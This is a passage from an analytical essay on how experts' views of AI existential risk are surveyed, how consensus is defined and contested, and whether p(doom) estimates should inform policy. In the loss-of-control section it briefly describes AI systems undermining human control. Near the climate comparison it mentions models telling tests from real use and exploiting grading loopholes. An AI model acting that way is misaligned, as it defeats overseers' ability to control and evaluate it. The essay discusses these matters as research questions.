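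Despite their general approval, the engineers described serious practical problems. Forty-four per cent found formal notation hard to understand, and 34% found it easy. Nearly three-quarters found it hard to spot specifications that contradict one another. Several doubted the methods could handle large systems at a reasonable cost. One safety engineer who said "very probably" had watched such projects fail too often in industry and thought formal verification was mostly not ready for production.

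Others distinguished a correct system from a safe one. The only engineer to answer "definitely not" argued that verification finds software errors, many of which have nothing to do with safety. Another pointed out that writing a correct specification is the harder part, and that making a flawed one consistent brings no benefit. These engineers were talking about cars, but critics of formal guarantees for AI make much the same point.

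Over half of the 41 engineers said they could definitely imagine using formal methods if the notation were easier to understand. AI may now be able to help by explaining formal statements in plain language or drafting them. That would remove one of the obstacles the engineers described, though someone would still have to check that the draft matched what they intended.

### The question nobody has asked

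No published survey appears to have measured what AI researchers in general think of provable safety. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI mentioned formal verification only as one example of safety research. None of the nine statements in Field's survey was about proofs.

Many researchers might not have a considered view on guaranteed safe AI. A third of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of the AI alignment problem, or had heard of it but knew nothing more, and guaranteed safe AI is a much more specialised subject. A survey would need to explain the idea before asking for an opinion, and supporters and critics would probably explain it differently.

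A survey question about formal verification would also need to specify what would be proved. Researchers could reasonably expect AI to help prove that a piece of banking software has no security holes, yet see no prospect of proving that a frontier model will never contribute to a catastrophe. A question that asks only about "formal verification" would combine these two opinions, as the survey by O'Brien and colleagues may have done.

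Nobody knows whether people with higher estimates of existential risk are more likely to support formal guarantees. O'Brien and colleagues did not collect risk estimates. The 2026 poll of specialists did, but it did not list formal methods as a separate option.

Believing that AI poses a high existential risk could plausibly make an expert either more or less likely to support formal approaches. Someone who thinks that a single failure could kill everyone has a strong reason to want more than tests. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, consider proofs the only route to controllable AGI. But people who give high risk estimates, such as safety specialists, often expect very capable AI soon. If they also think that proofs about such systems are decades away, they will prefer something faster, such as monitoring or a treaty to slow development. Even Jacob Tsimerman, whose new institute works on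 the mathematics of AI safety, expects a treaty to do far more good in the short term.

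## What counts as a consensus, and how it is contested

In the title of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, "consensus" refers to a text that participants at a meeting produced together. The word can also mean that most experts share a view, or that their estimates are close together. A field can have any one of these without the others.

### Counting who agrees

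The simplest measure of consensus is the share of experts who agree with a statement, but somebody has to decide how large a share is enough. Delphi studies, which question experts in several rounds, usually set a cut-off. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 such studies, the usual cut-offs were 70%, 75% and 80%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* describes another review in which the cut-offs ranged from 20% to 100%.

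In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which is a consensus if the cut-off is 70% but not if it is 75%. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which meets a cut-off of 75% but not 80%. Anyone who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can therefore choose whether they count as a consensus.

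The share of people who agree also depends on who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in July 2023, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, used a strict definition of consensus for ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for reducing them. On a five-point scale, at least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference, since everyone with a very strong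 view has to give the same top answer.

### Measuring how close the estimates are

The Delphi researchers did not apply their rule to the probability of catastrophic harm, on which the experts diverged sharply. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That fairly narrow interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, and an average of 120 people's answers can be precise even when the people disagree. Its width implies that the individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points, more than the average itself.

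O'Donovan and colleagues complain that surveys asking for probabilities "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in research. Publishing the range of answers beside the average would partly address this. For example, the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from almost zero to 1%.

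Measured in percentage points, the superforecasters agreed much more closely than the experts, with a range about one point wide compared with nearly twelve. But answers of 0.001% and 1% differ by a factor of a thousand, while answers of 10% and 50% differ by a factor of five. The ratio better indicates whether two people have the same picture of the world, but the difference in points matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability.

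Most people in a group can agree that a risk deserves attention while assigning it very different probabilities, as the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page accompanying a book that warns of extinction, quotes one signatory, the center's director Dan Hendrycks, putting his p(doom) above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists only "more than 0%" for another signatory, OpenAI's head Sam Altman.

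Conversely, if a hundred experts all gave probabilities between 4% and 6%, their estimates would be close, but they might still split evenly on whether the risk exceeds 5%.

### How the International AI Safety Report reaches its wording

The best-known attempt to write an agreed account of AI risks began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior advisers, companies, civil-society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel then comment on a fuller draft.

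More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members, so it isn't a sample of AI researchers. The UK government's list from July 2025 includes Canada's chief science adviser. Ireland's nominee for the first edition, the deputy head of a research funding agency, said he worked as a conduit to the country's AI experts (Silicon Republic, *‘The stakes are high’*, 2025).

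The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the first edition's rules for settling disputes. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report must also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

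According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. Senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who puts p(doom) at 10% to 20%; Arvind Narayanan, who thinks policymakers should disregard such figures; and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer the ESPAI questions. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was one of the writers. According to the introduction, all contributors share the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

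The 2026 edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible.

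Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use it, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. They judged that current systems lacked the ability, but their evidence ends in December 2025 and doesn't cover models released in 2026.

This account makes the disagreement easier to understand than a median does, but it doesn't show what share of experts holds each view. "Some experts" could be a twentieth of the field or more than half. The surveys count the people who hold each view but seldom record their reasons.

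*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from a group at Oxford, proposes that if consensus failed, a council could amend and approve a United Nations report by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. Such a vote would put a lower limit on how many members accepted the text. But it would measure the council's opinion, and governments might choose members for reasons other than expertise.

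The UN has since set up a 40-member scientific panel, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). SpaceDaily reports that the panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate science has the best-known counts of expert agreement. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) reports that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing recent warming. The famous 97% figure comes from 11,944 research abstracts. Of these, 4,014 took a position on the cause of the warming, and 97% of those attributed it to humans.

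Even this count is disputed. The economist Richard Tol at one point treated abstracts that took no position as not endorsing the consensus, which would lower the 97% to about 33% if done throughout. Cook and colleagues answer that the same method would show no consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts. A later count, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000.

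The climate counts concern a process that scientists have measured for decades. They can compare the observed warming with what different causes would produce, and publish the results. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so there are no findings about its causes to count. Counting papers that warn of one would mainly show what researchers choose to write about. It is also harder to infer a researcher's view from silence, because someone who does not mention extinction in a machine-learning paper may think the danger obvious, absurd or irrelevant to the paper.

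The 97% figure also concerns only the cause of past warming, not how much damage warming will do by 2100. A closer match for p(doom) would be the probability that climate change destroys civilisation, which cannot be estimated by counting those abstracts.

Expertise works differently in climate science and AI safety. In a 2009 survey, 47% of economic geologists, 64% of meteorologists and 97% of publishing climate scientists accepted that humans were causing climate change, according to Raw Story's *It's settled*. AI safety specialists are likewise more worried than machine-learning researchers in general. But people often enter AI safety because they are already worried, and specialists' estimates of the risk still range from a few per cent to near certainty. Climate scientists may also have chosen their field because they cared about warming, but they have had to test their conclusions against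 measurements.

The comparison holds better for some steps in the argument about AI. Researchers can now measure whether models can tell a test from real use, or exploit loopholes in the way people grade them. Reviewers could count and weigh those findings much as they do in climate science. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from such behaviour would still require a judgement that no experiment has tested.

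### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI at all. They say that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that an estimate can't serve as one without an explanation behind it. They think forecasters can't provide that explanation.

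Most risk estimates rely on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who are called a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

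A reliable theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no comparable theory of either.

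Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is almost no evidence of skill at predicting very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better score.

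That number is so large partly because chance variation in the questions obscures the small difference in skill. On the same assumptions, if both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament of that size is conceivable, but it would have to use ordinary rare events, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI. The objection about reference classes is therefore stronger than the one about scoring.

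Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that existing estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to work on it, and some common scoring rules penalize forecasters far more for ruling out something that happens than for overstating a remote risk. They think predictions of AI's economic effects or its performance on realistic tasks can help governments, because people can check them. But they want policymakers to ignore surveys that only average researchers' answers, which would include the ESPAI figures.

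Amanda Shendruk made a similar case for general readers in September 2026, a week after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his widely reported estimate of more than 10%. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because extinction has no baseline comparable to the physics and centuries of records behind a rain forecast, or the hundred years of safety data behind the odds of dying in a plane crash. She thinks averaging experts' guesses only combines many baseless numbers into one.

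Shendruk's argument about averages is too strong as a general rule. The median short-range forecast in the 2022 tournament beat the typical participant's because individual errors partly cancelled out. But combining forecasts does not remove errors that everybody shares, which are the ones to worry about here. Shendruk also misstates Hubinger's ten-year estimate as a forecast for 2030, which makes it sound more alarming than it was.

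She adds that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents. This may be a good reason for journalists to give p(doom) less space, but it doesn't affect whether the probability is high or low.

### Deciding without an agreed number

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the podcast Doom Debates accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that people can hold about any event, including a unique one. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that such probabilities are legitimate in principle. They object that p(doom) estimates are too poorly supported to justify government action.

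A better reply starts from the decision. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities for unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus. A government has to allow or restrict something whether or not it has a good estimate, and its choice implies a view of the risk. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk whose probability is p, and the catastrophe would cost L. On average, the policy is worth its cost if

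p × r × L > C, or p > C / (rL).

A government that weighs costs and benefits in this way and rejects the policy is acting as if p were below that level. If it declines to state a number, it is still making that assumption, but the assumption is harder to challenge.

For example, a policy might cost $100 billion and remove 1% of the risk of extinction from AI. In the table, the loss from extinction is measured in years of world output, at $100 trillion a year, and the probabilities are the tournament's medians.

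| Loss counted | Policy is worthwhile if the risk exceeds | AI experts (3%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of output | 1% | Yes | No |
| 100 years | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | Yes | Yes |

In the last two rows, the groups' eightfold disagreement makes no difference. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result with a much more detailed economic model, in which even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. So a rough idea of the risk may be enough to make a decision.

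The table also shows a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. An advocate who counts enough future losses can make almost any policy look worthwhile at almost any probability. The result then depends on how the advocate values the distant future and hardly at all on evidence about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This rules out any policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, much as an estimate near zero would, so it is less neutral than it sounds. They defend it by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but someone who would put the burden on those who impose a risk on everybody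 else could accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of forecasting and still favour restrictions.

They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about which policies raise it.

Another reader pointed out that p(doom) doesn't specify what people will do about the danger. With an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody acts. AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful, so it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean. One expert may answer 5% because he thinks the danger is small, and another because she thinks it is large but expects governments to act on it. The second would give a higher number if she learned that governments had read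 her 5% and decided to do nothing.

A policymaker mainly needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk. Two experts who put the risk at 2% and 20% might agree that a measure would cut it by a tenth, or that it would achieve nothing. Researchers could ask experts to estimate the risk with and without the measure, as the Delphi researchers did for "pragmatic" precautions in general. But the study did not define these precautions, so experts may have had different policies in mind.
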